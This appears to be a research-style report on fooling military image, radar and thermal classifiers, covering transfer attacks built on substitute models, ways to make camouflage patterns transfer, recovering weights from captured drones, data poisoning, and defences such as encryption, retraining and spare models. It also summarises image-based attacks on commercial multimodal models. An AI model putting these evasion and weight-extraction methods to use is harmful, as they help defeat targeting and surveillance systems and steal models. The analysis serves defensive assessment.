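If the analysts did notice the tests, they could mislead the deceiver by holding their fire on trucks painted in one particular scheme. He might then paint all his trucks that way, trusting results that his enemy controlled, as the Germans trusted the V-1 reports. The analysts would have to let some real targets go in the meantime. Even without a plan to mislead him, an army that fires at only some of the trucks it finds makes each test less reliable.

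These defences are much weaker when the deceiver tests a unit on a bench. The unit's owner can't see the queries, and a detection program inside the unit would have to keep a record of them. The deceiver may be able to erase that record or restore an earlier copy of it. The owner can still design the unit to hide its scores or add noise to them, but this mostly increases the number of queries the deceiver needs, and the deceiver can easily make more on a bench.

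## Can an attack built on a substitute fool a model the attacker has never seen?

A deceiver who has neither the enemy's classifier nor a captured unit to query must use a transfer attack, which he computes on a substitute model that he has trained or downloaded. The attack works only to the extent that the substitute resembles the enemy's model.

### Why attacks transfer

A classifier responds to whatever details appeared with the label in its training pictures. For a truck, these may be the edge of a tyre, the corner of a window or the strip of shadow under the body. If two teams train different networks on similar pictures, both networks will respond to many of the same details, so a pattern that disrupts those details can mislead both. Some of these details may mean nothing to a person, such as a faint texture that one type of camera leaves in every picture.

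Models can also resemble each other because they were built from the same earlier model. Engineers often take a model already trained on a large general collection of pictures (pretraining) and adjust it to their own task. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, suggest that this adjustment does not erase the sensitivities a model picked up in pretraining. An army that builds its classifier on a public model may therefore give an attacker part of a good substitute.

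An attack can work even if the substitute only roughly resembles the target. In the made-up classifier with 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, an attacker who knew every weight could lower the sum by 2.0, while random changes moved it by about 0.02. Suppose an attacker's substitute has the right sign for only 60 percent of the weights. He then changes 6,000 pixels in the right direction and 4,000 in the wrong one, a net of 2,000 in the right direction. Each pixel shifts the sum by 0.0002, so the sum falls by 0.4, twenty times the effect of random changes.

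Changing each pixel by 0.02, the attack would lower a truck's score only from 0.90 to 0.86. To bring the score down to 0.5, the attacker would have to change each pixel by 0.11. Somebody might notice a change that large in an image file, but paint can easily produce it.

For a substitute that gets a share p of the signs right, on an object that covers N pixels, the general rule is:

strength compared with random change = (2p − 1) × √N

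A truck that covers 220 pixels in a satellite picture gives the attacker with the 60 percent substitute a factor of only three.

### RAND's five levels of knowledge

Zhang and colleagues, the RAND team that filmed the Jeep, also measured how much each piece of knowledge about a model helps an attacker. They tested five attacks. One, a white-box attack on a simple network, cut the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a public picture collection, from 73 to 8 percent. In the other four, the attacker knew less and had to compute the attack on a substitute.

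| What the attacker has | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, weights included | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

One attacker knew only the training data and guessed the architecture wrongly, using 32 hidden layers where the target had 64. Another knew only the architecture and had to collect his own pictures. A third knew neither, but still did 85 percent as much damage as the attacker who had the model itself.

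The team then repeated the last attack after heavily blurring the pictures that the attacker used to train his substitute, to represent a difference in resolution or sensor between the two sides. The blurring weakened the attack, leaving the target with an accuracy of 20 percent instead of 18.

These numbers probably overstate how well a substitute works compared with the model itself. The pictures were only 32 pixels wide, the network was simple, and the attacker altered image files, not objects. The attacker also used the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step. With many small steps, an attacker who held the model would probably have pushed its accuracy close to zero, which would have increased his advantage over an attacker with a substitute. The difference between 57 and 58 points is too small to show whether data or architecture matters more. The team used blurring to simulate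 a difference in data, so the attacker's pictures were probably much like the defender's before the blurring. Zhang and colleagues warn that results may vary from case to case and recommend that the Department of Defense run similar tests on the models it actually uses.

### Substitutes trained on different data

Mamede and colleagues varied the resemblance between substitute and target much more systematically. They trained 60 deepfake detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of manipulated pictures. Each detector labels a picture of a face as real or manipulated. For each one, they altered 2,000 fake pictures to make it label them as real, then tested the altered pictures on the other 59.

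The first attack, AutoAttack, is a standard package of strong methods. The second computed its changes over slightly rotated, shifted, resized and noisy copies of each picture. Both fooled the detector they were computed on more than 99 percent of the time. Against another detector, AutoAttack succeeded 7 percent of the time on average, and the second attack 20 percent.

The results behind these averages varied widely between pairs of substitute and target. For AutoAttack, using the same network design for both models added 22 percentage points, while using the same training data added only 3. For the second attack, shared pretraining added 21 points and shared training data added 19. Which secret about the enemy's model is most worth stealing therefore depends on the method of attack.

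Mamede and colleagues also asked how well an attacker could do with many substitutes, none of which had the target's network design or its full set of manipulated pictures. They counted a success if at least one altered version of a picture fooled the target, and the success rate was 64 percent. That is an upper limit, because it gives the attacker the best of at least 60 attempts on each picture, and without feedback he can't know which attempt is best. The models also had some things in common, since half of the permitted substitutes shared the target's pretraining and the pictures came from the same source collection.

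A deceiver with one paint scheme and no feedback is closer to the 7 or 20 percent. If he gets some feedback, he could compute each of the 16 schemes in his field test on a different substitute. But these attacks were limited to changing each pixel by about 3 percent of the brightness range. Paint can change it far more, and a stronger change can make up for a poorer substitute.

Few other studies separate the effect of the data from that of the network. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) noted that researchers had studied differences in architecture extensively but knew little about differences in data source. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), Serrano, Umlil and Thomas applied the same scheme to five deepfake detectors and two collections of pictures. According to Mamede and colleagues, the attacks in that study still worked when both the model and the data differed.

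The attacker uses his own pictures again when he computes the pattern. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) found that the choice of pictures hardly mattered for CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text. Patterns succeeded 69 percent of the time when computed on one public collection and 65 percent when computed on another. The choice of substitute models mattered more. But the choice of pictures seems to have mattered a great deal in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, the Fraunhofer study of splinter patterns. Patterns computed on ordinary photographs lowered a detector's average precision by 0.06 to 0.08 when put on the clothes of computer-generated people, while patterns computed on the generated people lowered it by 0.35 to 0.51. The patterns computed on generated people had also been fitted to whole garments from the start, which may explain much of the difference.

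An army trains its classifier partly on private pictures, and no public study has tested an attack on such a target. But those pictures show the deceiver's own trucks, which he can photograph from every side and in more kinds of weather than the enemy has seen them in. He still lacks the enemy's camera, the enemy's pretrained model, and the pictures of sheds and boulders used to train the classifier to tell trucks from other objects.

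### How attackers make a pattern transfer better

An attacker can compute a pattern on several substitutes at once. Suppose he has nine substitutes for the made-up classifier, each gets 60 percent of the signs right, and their mistakes are independent. If he uses the majority sign for each pixel, he will be right 73 percent of the time, and the sum will fall by 0.93 instead of the 0.4 he would get with one substitute. If all nine make the same mistakes, the majority vote will do no better than one substitute.

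The attacker therefore needs substitutes that differ from each other. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed the gradients of many vehicle detectors on the same pictures and chose the models whose gradients pointed in the least similar directions. Two detectors of nearly the same design worked much less well together than two dissimilar ones. Success against unseen models rose as the team went from two substitutes to four, but a fifth added very little because the first four already covered its gradient directions. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) makes a similar recommendation on theoretical grounds, advising a mix of models that differ in training method as well as architecture.

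*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) found the same levelling off in an attack on GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model that reads pictures and text. Attacks built on a single substitute succeeded 13 or 16 percent of the time, depending on the substitute. Using two together raised the rate to 41 percent, and using four raised it only to 45 percent.

Gradients from very different substitutes can conflict. One may point toward a lighter door and another toward a darker one, so they partly cancel if the attacker simply adds them up. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore divided the vehicle's surface into small squares and reconciled the gradients separately in each.

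Computing a pattern over varied views also helps it fool unseen models. Attackers already use many distances and angles so that the pattern works outdoors, and this also makes it less likely to depend on a quirk of one model. Liu, Wang and colleagues also blanked out random blocks of the pattern during the computation, so that the effect could not depend on one small area. Without this step, success in simulation against unseen convolutional networks, the older of the two main families of vision model, fell from 82 to 76 percent. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, varied the exposure and colour balance of the pictures for the same purpose.

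A third method targets features that many models share. A network processes a picture in layers, and different networks often compute similar things in the middle layers even when their final steps differ. Liu, Wang and colleagues designed their pattern to flatten those layers' response to the vehicle as well as lower the final score. Without the flattening, success fell from 82 to 69 percent against unseen convolutional networks and from 80 to 65 percent against unseen transformers, a newer type of network.

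### Tests on vehicles and people in 2026

Liu, Wang and colleagues also printed their pattern on film, wrapped it around a 1:18 scale model car, and photographed the car from various angles and distances in different conditions. They counted an attack as successful when a detector's confidence that the image contained a car fell below 50 percent. The pattern succeeded 66 percent of the time against the four substitutes, 73 percent against unseen convolutional networks and 71 percent against unseen transformers. These rates are about 10 percentage points lower than in simulation.

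Oddly, the pattern worked better against other detectors than against the four substitutes it was computed on. The team had chosen those four because they differed from one another, and some of the other detectors were probably easier to fool.

This is the year's best physical evidence that a vehicle pattern can transfer, but it covers only short distances. A camera two metres from a 1:18 model has about the same view as one 36 metres from a real car, and the team computed the pattern from simulated views that went no farther than 40 metres. A detector whose owner has set its threshold at 30 percent would also still report a vehicle detected with just under 50 percent confidence.

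Fang and colleagues repainted vehicles in photographs to match their surroundings and reported even larger effects on unseen models. They computed each design on one of two detectors, then tested it on the other and two more. The smallest drop in average precision was 47.1 points, from 85.6 to 38.5 percent, on pictures taken from the ground. On aerial pictures from New Zealand, where one pixel covers 12.5 cm, average precision fell from 95–98 percent to 11–39 percent.

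Part of that drop did not depend on a substitute. When Fang and colleagues used ordinary camouflage, repainting the vehicles to match a nearby surface or a house without computing anything against a detector, precision on the aerial pictures fell from about 98 percent to between 53 and 92 percent. Their projector test with small models used 15 pictures and the same detector that the designs were computed on, so it is not evidence about transfer to other detectors.

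*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested clothing patterns designed to hide people from detectors, and the results depended heavily on the choice of substitute. A pattern computed on one detector, Faster R-CNN, hid simulated people from seven others between 40 and 96 percent of the time. A pattern computed on YOLOv8, from a popular family of fast detectors, succeeded between 14 and 79 percent of the time. Against YOLOv8, the Faster R-CNN pattern worked 66 percent of the time, and the pattern computed on YOLOv8 worked 67 percent of the time. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* found no architecture that was generally the best substitute, so a deceiver can't assume that Faster R-CNN would be the better substitute elsewhere.

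Yan and colleagues also printed their pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer from a drone. They report that the pattern stayed effective against several detectors as the pose, angle and distance changed. But they had computed it for cameras only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, far from the view of a drone looking straight down.

The Fraunhofer team's patterns, computed on one version of YOLO, lowered the average precision of versions 9 to 12 by 0.37 on average, with drops for individual models ranging from 0.18 to 0.51. All these models were trained on the same public image dataset, so the result shows transfer between related models. The aerial detectors that Fang and colleagues attacked probably shared training images too, since all four did so well on the same New Zealand photographs.

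*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives another reason to read high rates with care. Researchers often test with a single substitute, and the study found that a lucky choice can by itself produce a high rate. It also explains that a poor choice can waste much of the pattern if the substitute is sensitive to many pixels that the target smooths over or ignores.

### Closed commercial models

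Commercial models that can describe pictures are the closest thing in public research to a secret target, because their owners publish neither the weights nor the full training data. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), an attack computed on five public models altered images so that a closed model would describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. By a strict standard of similarity, it succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-4o, 18 percent against the newer GPT-5.4, and 25 to 31 percent against versions of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. An earlier method succeeded 2 percent of the time against GPT-5.4. Jia and colleagues improved on earlier methods again in October 2026.

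Secrecy didn't make these models immune. Someone hiding a truck would also have an easier task, since any wrong description would do. But the attackers worked on image files, and commercial models probably learned from many of the same web pictures as the public substitutes. The similarity between substitute and target matters here too. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* reports that its attack succeeded 82 percent of the time on the CLIP model used for reference, but only 39 to 52 percent of the time on other image-reading components. A military program trained on overhead pictures of vehicles may have less in common with CLIP than those components do.

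### Radar and infrared

A substitute for a radar classifier has to work on radar images. An attacker can't paint a pattern onto a radar echo, so researchers have simulated placing corner reflectors around the vehicle. In *SAIPAS* (2025), reflector positions computed on one small SAR network fooled another network 77 percent of the time, but positions computed on other networks often transferred poorly. With only three reflectors, the fooling rate was 41 percent.

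Public SAR images of military vehicles are scarce, so researchers often use MSTAR, a U.S. Air Force collection from the 1990s with ten types of vehicle. The substitute and target models then learn from images of the same vehicles on the same ground. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, note that SAR classifiers tend to rely too much on the background. If both models have learned the background of one collection, they may share a weakness that a classifier trained on other terrain lacks, so published success rates could overstate how well an attack would work against a real radar.

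The RAND team degraded a SAR detector's performance without using a substitute model. When the team added a simulated reflector one foot wide to the centre of each vehicle, the detector's average precision fell from 57 to 32 percent, until the team retrained it. Reflectors scattered at random over the scene had no effect.

The Fraunhofer paper describes how another team fooled thermal detectors with clothing that carried pieces of aerogel, a very light insulating material, arranged in a pattern like a QR code. The clothing worked while its wearers moved about. An attacker can therefore compute a pattern for heat as well as for colour, but he needs a substitute trained on thermal images.

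### Knowing in advance whether a pattern will work

A success rate over thousands of pictures is little help to a deceiver who is about to paint forty trucks with one pattern. If his substitute is a poor match for the target model, the pattern may fail on all forty. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites 2021 work in which Katzir and Elovici found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example would transfer to an unseen model.

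He can make a partial check by leaving one of his models out of the computation and testing the finished pattern on it, as the British tested the petrol tins on interpreters who had not helped to hide them. If the pattern fails, he can reject it before painting any trucks. If it succeeds, he learns that his own models resemble each other, but he still has to guess how much the enemy's resembles them. He could also paint the trucks in several patterns, each computed on a different group of substitutes, so that one bad guess would not expose them all.

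## How well do secrecy and frequent updating protect a military classifier?

A deceiver who has a copy of the enemy's model doesn't need to guess how well a substitute model matches it. His chance of getting a copy depends mainly on where the enemy runs the model. An army that sorts satellite pictures can keep its classifier on a guarded server, so the deceiver has to break into the network or find someone inside who will copy the weights. A drone or missile that chooses its target without a radio link has to carry the whole model, and some of these weapons land unexploded in the deceiver's territory. Ukraine can recover Russian targeting computers in its own cities, whereas the British sent parachutists to Bruneval to get parts of a German radar.

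### What Ukraine found in Russian weapons

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published its examination of the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Its computer was a Jetson Orin, a small module that the American company Nvidia makes for running AI models. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the drone also carried a 128-gigabyte drive. The agency suggested that the drive held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to find its way when jamming blocked satellite navigation. *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* also presents this as a presumption.

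The agency announced in August 2026 that it had found the same module in the S-71M Monochrome, a new cruise missile. Levytska, in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*, quotes the agency as saying that the part "may indicate" the use of AI. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) counts four families of Russian weapons with this module, and points out that finding a chip on a board proves only that the hardware was there.

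The wreckage of a Molniya, a cheap Russian drone that resembles a model aircraft, revealed more. The drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that, according to Ukrainian officials, the drone's Jetson module had no encryption, so they could see the terrain images that kept it on course. They also examined code that showed what kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise, such as propane tanks.

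Neither Kramer nor Meduza's summary of the report, *NYT* (2026), mentions anyone recovering the weights. The module very probably contained them. The drone had no antenna to send its pictures to a distant computer, so the model had to run on board. The module therefore had to load the weights from permanent storage each time it started. The explosion may have destroyed that storage in some drones, but others failed to detonate, and forensic engineers can often read memory chips even from damaged drones. If Ukraine extracted the weights, it had little reason to announce it.

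The account of the module's contents relies on statements by Ukrainian officials, who showed the reporters the wreckage of two drones. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were Jetson Orins, but photographs can't show what the officials read from the modules.

These files would help a deceiver even without the weights. The terrain images indicate which ground the drone's owner meant it to cross, which is part of knowing when and from where the enemy looks. The target types show which objects the classifier has a label for, so someone building dummies could avoid imitating objects the drone doesn't look for, though he still wouldn't know how good a dummy has to be.

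Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer at a Russian drone developer, has made a larger claim about the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses. He said that his engineers had run the Hornet's computer in simulated flight and made it carry out missions and find targets until they understood how it worked, and that this gave them access to the drone's protocols and data libraries (Миронов, 2026, *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"*). This would be a bench test of a captured unit, with a simulator in place of printed pictures.

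Kuzyakin offered no public evidence, and he has an interest in the story. According to Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026), he said that studying foreign drones, including their developers' mistakes, was an important part of his own work on autonomous drones. In October he had played down the Hornet in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), saying that it used preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition, not "smart" AI. The two statements are compatible, because a recognition program that stays the same from flight to flight is easier to study than one that changes.

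### Encryption and tamper protection

The Molniya's builders could have encrypted its storage with the software Nvidia supplies with its Jetson modules. Encryption scrambles data with a secret number called a key, and a modern key has so many possible values that nobody can find it by trying them all. But the drone needs the key to load its model. If the builders leave the key in the same storage, whoever finds the drone can use it to decrypt the model.

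Builders can put the key in a protected part of the processor that ordinary programs can't read. The launch crew can also load it just before take-off into memory that loses its contents when the power fails. Some equipment has sensors that erase the key when someone opens the case.

Encryption and tamper sensors don't fully protect the weights. While the drone is running, its working memory holds them in decrypted form. A well-equipped laboratory can sometimes work out a key from tiny variations in a chip's power consumption. Sensors that erase the key too readily may disable a drone that gets bumped on its owner's side of the front. The deceiver may also have many units to practise on. In May 2025 a Ukrainian specialist, Serhii Beskrestnov, estimated that Russia was using 30 to 50 V2Us a day, according to Long War Journal. If even one in twenty came down intact, Ukraine would get about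 two a day and could ruin several while learning to extract the weights.

Encrypted storage doesn't stop a deceiver from testing a captured drone on a bench if the drone still starts normally. A decryption key that is erased when the drone loses power prevents such testing, because the model can't load without it.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested a different safeguard, adding a secret processing step between the camera and the model. Shuffling the pixels of every picture in a way that was hard for an attacker to copy made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model. But the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percent, because networks of this kind rely on patterns in neighbouring pixels. Shuffling could suit a guarded server if the owner accepted the loss of accuracy. It would probably protect a captured drone less well, because the shuffling order would be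 on the same module as the weights.

### Other ways a model can leak

Keeping a model on a server makes it harder for an enemy to capture, but staff with access can still steal it. William Kampiles compromised the KH-11 reconnaissance satellite with one manual that he carried out of the CIA. A detector small enough for a drone might have 25 million weights, which at two bytes each take up 50 megabytes and fit on an ordinary memory stick.

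The owner may not notice that the weights have been stolen, since the original model keeps working. Smith and Ingram's point that an intruder has better options than adversarial inputs holds if he wants to do damage at once, for example by deleting the reports on his trucks. But the owner would probably discover and repair that damage, whereas an intruder who quietly copies the weights can use them for as long as the model stays in service.

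Using contractors gives more people access to the training data. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence will train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. One person watching eight hours a day would need about 170 years to see it all, so preparing such a collection takes a large workforce, good software or both. A deceiver who obtained a leaked sample could see the cameras, heights and angles used for the training pictures and imitate them when training a substitute classifier.

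Developers also give away information in public. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation, traces the work of a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. In 2022 he spoke about drone cameras and navigation without GPS, and he was later named on patents for recognising military equipment automatically. Patents usually describe a method without giving the network's weights, but an attacker can learn from them which kind of network to try first.

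The attacker may not need a leak to find a good starting point. Zhang and colleagues observe that developers tend to settle on the same methods for the same task, so someone who knows only that a system recognises images can guess its general type. American government agencies published MSTAR, the radar collection, and xView, a large set of labelled satellite pictures on which RAND trained one of its detectors. An army saves time and money by starting from a public collection or a public pretrained model, but the enemy can use the same one.

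Exports carry a similar risk, because the seller can't choose the buyer's future governments. The United States sold F-14 fighters to Iran in the 1970s and lost control of them in the 1979 revolution. A seller can put a different classifier in the export version, but if it trains both on the same pictures or from the same base model, the exported classifier will still give an enemy a good substitute for the one the seller keeps.

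### How much of an attack survives an update

When the owner retrains a model, an attack computed on the old version becomes a transfer attack on the new one. In the made-up classifier, an attacker whose substitute had 60 percent of the signs right could lower the sum by 0.4. If an update reduces the agreement to 55 percent, the factor 2p − 1 falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the attack lowers the sum by only 0.2. To bring a truck's score from 0.90 down to 0.5, the attacker then has to change each pixel by 0.22 instead of 0.11, which is still possible with paint.

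An update that changes signs at random has to change a quarter of them to have this effect. It would also halve the effect of a pattern computed on a captured copy, from 2.0 to 1.0. An update that changes only 5 percent of the signs leaves the pattern with 90 percent of its effect. With one such update a month, the pattern would lose half its effect in six to seven months.

How much a real update changes depends on what the owner does. One of RAND's attackers knew the training pictures and the architecture but not the weights, so he trained his own copy from a different random start. He did only two percentage points less damage than the attacker who had the weights. If an owner retrains the same architecture on the same pictures, an attacker with the old weights is in much the same position as the one who trained his own copy, so such retraining would protect very little.

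Two other experiments suggest that attacks can survive retraining. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that many altered pictures that fooled one network also fooled another trained on different pictures from the same collection. Ban and Dong showed in 2022 that a pattern computed on a public pretrained model can still work after others adjust the model to their own tasks. Both experiments used image files, where the pattern reaches the program exactly as the attacker computed it. A pattern that barely works outdoors against the old version is more likely to fail against the new one.

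An owner who wants an update to hinder an attacker should change more than the training pictures, because in Mamede and colleagues' tests, a shared network design or pretraining also helped attacks transfer between models. Changing the design and pretraining takes more work than a routine update, and the new model may be worse at its ordinary job.

### Retraining against a known disguise

Retraining helps much more when the owner has pictures of the disguise. The simulated reflectors in RAND's radar test cut the detector's average precision from 57 to 32 percent. Zhang and colleagues then retrained the detector to recognise vehicles with such reflectors, and its average precision rose back to 56 percent. They conclude that because retraining is easy, an attacker can use a trick only once if the owner discovers it.

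The test made the defender's work easy because every reflector had the same size and position. A deceiver could move the reflectors or use different sizes, and the defender might have to collect new examples each time. The team also expected that large enough reflectors would hide a vehicle completely, but did not test them. If they did hide it, retraining would not help, because the image would contain no trace of the vehicle.

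A military can retrain its classifier against a disguise only after someone notices the disguise. A dummy that fools the classifier produces a false alarm, and the analyst who rejects it has a new training picture. A hidden truck that the classifier misses raises no alarm, so nothing prompts an analyst to look at it. Suppose the classifier wrongly rejects 20 pictures of painted trucks a day, and analysts check a random 1 percent of everything it rejects. They have an 18 percent chance of seeing one of the trucks on a given day and a 76 percent chance within a week. If they check only 0.1 percent, they will take about 50 days on average to see one.

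Zhang and colleagues estimate that once someone notices an attack, developing a fix takes days to weeks and installing the new software takes hours. They give no fixed time for noticing the attack, because that depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. They compare this to the radio and radar contest of the Second World War, in which the side that recognised a defeated device sooner and replaced it faster had the advantage.

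### How often armies update their models

Militaries seldom publish how often they update their classifiers. The U.S. Navy's Project AMMO, which retrains the software that underwater drones use to recognise mines, has reportedly cut update time from about six months to days. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that drone models in Ukraine still needed people to modify and train them for new environments.

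Russia seems to use its attacks partly to improve its models. According to DroneXL, Beskrestnov wrote in July 2026 that Russia was training its neural network on the V2U. The commander of air defences in Zaporizhzhia said the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes so they could fix them. This shows that the models change, but not how often or how much.

The deceiver also needs time. Suppose the enemy installs a new version every 30 days, and the deceiver takes 20 days to recover a drone, compute a pattern and repaint his trucks. Even if he starts on the day a new version is installed, his pattern will face that version for only ten days and will then have to work as a transfer attack against the next one. If the enemy updates every two weeks, the pattern will always be at least one version behind, and its usefulness will depend on how much of its effect survives the updates.

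These figures apply only if every drone gets the update. A drone in a crate keeps the version it left the factory with, and one without an antenna can't receive a new version in flight. An army with thousands of drones will probably use several versions at once, which gives it one advantage, because a pattern that fools one version may fail against another.

Each update also carries risks. An army that updates every week has only a week to test each version, and a model retrained to detect a new disguise may have become worse at recognising trucks in snow. If the new pictures come from the battlefield, the deceiver can influence them. By repeatedly showing the enemy harmless vehicles with a particular marking, he might train the next version to ignore that marking. Researchers call this data poisoning, and it would work only if the owner labelled the pictures as the deceiver hoped.

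### Keeping spare models

An owner who fears that a classifier will be stolen can prepare replacements. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues examined, the owner splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, and uses one of them. If someone steals that model's weights, the owner switches to a spare that the thief has never seen.

But a model trained on less data is weaker. RAND's classifier for small pictures was 18 percent accurate when attacked by someone who knew neither its data nor its architecture. When RAND trained three models on a third of the data each, they were only 10 to 12 percent accurate under the same attack. The table combines this result with RAND's figure for stolen weights and assumes that the owner notices the theft and changes models at once.

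| Owner's choice | Accuracy under attack if nobody steals the weights | Accuracy under attack after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all the data | 18% | 8% |
| Three models trained on a third each | 10–12% | 10–12% |

The spares gain two to four points after a theft but lose six to eight if there is none. They are worth having only if the chance of theft is above roughly 60 to 80 percent, because at those values the single model's average accuracy falls to 12 and 10 percent, respectively. Zhang and colleagues recommend spares only when the weights are very likely to be stolen. That might be true for a cheap drone that flies over enemy territory every day.

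The bottom right figure may overstate how well the spares protect the owner, because a thief who holds one of the three models knows more than the attacker in the test. The owner could also train the spares on all the data from different random starts. RAND's figures suggest that such a spare would keep about 10 percent after a theft, which is no worse than the lower end of the range for split data. Until the theft, the owner would still have the 18 percent.

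### Human review and several sensors

RAND's favourable view of the defender depends partly on protections outside the classifier. In its scenario, the army uses cameras, SAR and intercepted radio signals to look for a valuable object. Software combines the results, and people review the positive detections.

How much protection several sensors give depends on how the software combines them. Suppose a painted truck escapes the camera's classifier 70 percent of the time and the radar's 20 percent of the time, and the two errors are independent. If either detection is enough to alert an analyst, the truck escapes only 14 percent of the time, although the analyst must also deal with false alarms from both sensors. Now suppose the system requires two of three sensors to agree, and the truck's crew keep their radio off, so the radio sensor detects nothing. The camera and the radar must then both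 detect the truck, which happens 24 percent of the time. The truck escapes the other 76 percent of the time, slightly more often than it would escape the camera alone.

Zhang and colleagues warn against simple majority votes for a similar reason. They studied the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, and by their account two of the three failed to identify her correctly. Several sensors can therefore fail together even without a deceiver. The software also changed its label for her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds and discarded her earlier path each time, so it could not predict where she was going. Zhang and colleagues recommend that military software keep track of each object even when its label changes.

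Cheap autonomous drones may have neither protection. The Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia carried cameras but no antenna, so nobody could review a target before the drone attacked it. A dummy only has to fool the program on such a drone, whereas in an intelligence system it also has to fool an analyst. These drones' classifiers have the least backup, and they are also the ones an enemy is most likely to capture.

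### RAND's judgement and its critics

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the U.S. Department of Defense than academic research implies. Their main reasons were that the attacker can't control the camera's distance or angle, that a pattern large enough to be visible from far away is impractical, and that ordinary camouflage often works better for less money. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks, and suspected that other researchers had shown only their best examples.

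This conclusion depends little on secrecy. Their own experiment suggests that secrecy offers little protection, since the attacker who knew none of the model's details did almost as much damage as the one who had a copy. In a footnote, they call the advantage from knowing such details minor and advise the department to compare the cost of protecting them with the benefit. Yet their main recommendations include protecting the weights and the training data first.

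That advice is sounder than RAND's experiment suggests. RAND's researchers suspected that the attacker's substitute closely resembled the target because their public picture collection was so uniform. Mamede and colleagues found that ignorance of the target hurt the attacker much more than it did in RAND's experiment. An army with unusual training data and its own camera probably gains more from secrecy than RAND measured, though nobody outside such an army can say how much more.

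The Belfer Center is more alarmed because it thinks attackers have a built-in advantage. Smith and Ingram consider an ordinary break-in more practical. The three positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different systems. RAND's scenario was a long-range search for a valuable object, with human review. The Belfer Center's argument applies better to a program that acts alone. Smith and Ingram's applies best to a server, where an intruder can change the results without painting anything.

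RAND's judgement is weakest for attack drones, because they fly towards their targets. The printed patterns in its desert test stopped affecting the detectors above about 100 feet (30 metres), and a diving drone passes below that height. But at 25 metres a second, it covers the last 30 metres in little more than a second, which is probably too little time to choose another target. A pattern would have to work at the distance where the drone chooses its target, and RAND did not test that.

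Zhang and colleagues were also less confident about sound than about pictures. They cite FAKEBOB, which attacks speaker-recognition programs using only queries. It succeeded in 34 to 68 percent of transfer tests and in 70 to 100 percent of tests over the air. They thought such attacks could be approaching military relevance, although researchers had usually tested them in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. When the RAND team sent voice clips over a real radio, even the unaltered ones arrived with too much static for the software to transcribe.

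RAND recommended that the department repeat the attacks on its own systems to find out which ones matter. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has since started a programme called SABER to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions. The team's methods include adversarial patches and model theft. This is a better test than attacking public models, because the team can work with the real sensors and software. The army would still have to repeat the tests after major updates, since a pattern that failed against one version of a model might work against the next.

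## What have armies done against machine vision without knowing the model?

Soldiers have tried to fool machine vision with a cardboard box, old tyres, white paint and mannequins. Nobody seems to have computed any of these disguises from a model. Their makers needed only a fair idea of the images used to train the program.

### Eight Marines and a person detector

The best-known case comes from a test in DARPA's Squad X programme, which was developing a system to warn a squad of soldiers that people were approaching. For six days, a squad of U.S. Marines walked around in front of the detector to provide training examples. On the seventh day, the Marines played a game that any of them could win by touching the system's robot without being detected.

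Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a story from a book by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, who heard it from the DARPA official Phil Root. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two more approached under a cardboard box, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The camera system detected none of the eight Marines who took part.

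The account implies that the same Marines had supplied the detector's training examples and so knew what it had learned from, which an enemy would seldom know. According to Business Insider, Scharre wrote that the detector "had been trained to detect humans walking".

Eight successes out of eight is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because each pair probably succeeded or failed together, which leaves at most six separate attempts. A trick that works 61 percent of the time would succeed six times in a row about once in twenty. The account doesn't include how often the detector noticed Marines who walked up to it without a trick that day, so nobody can tell how much the tricks added. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do by 2023.

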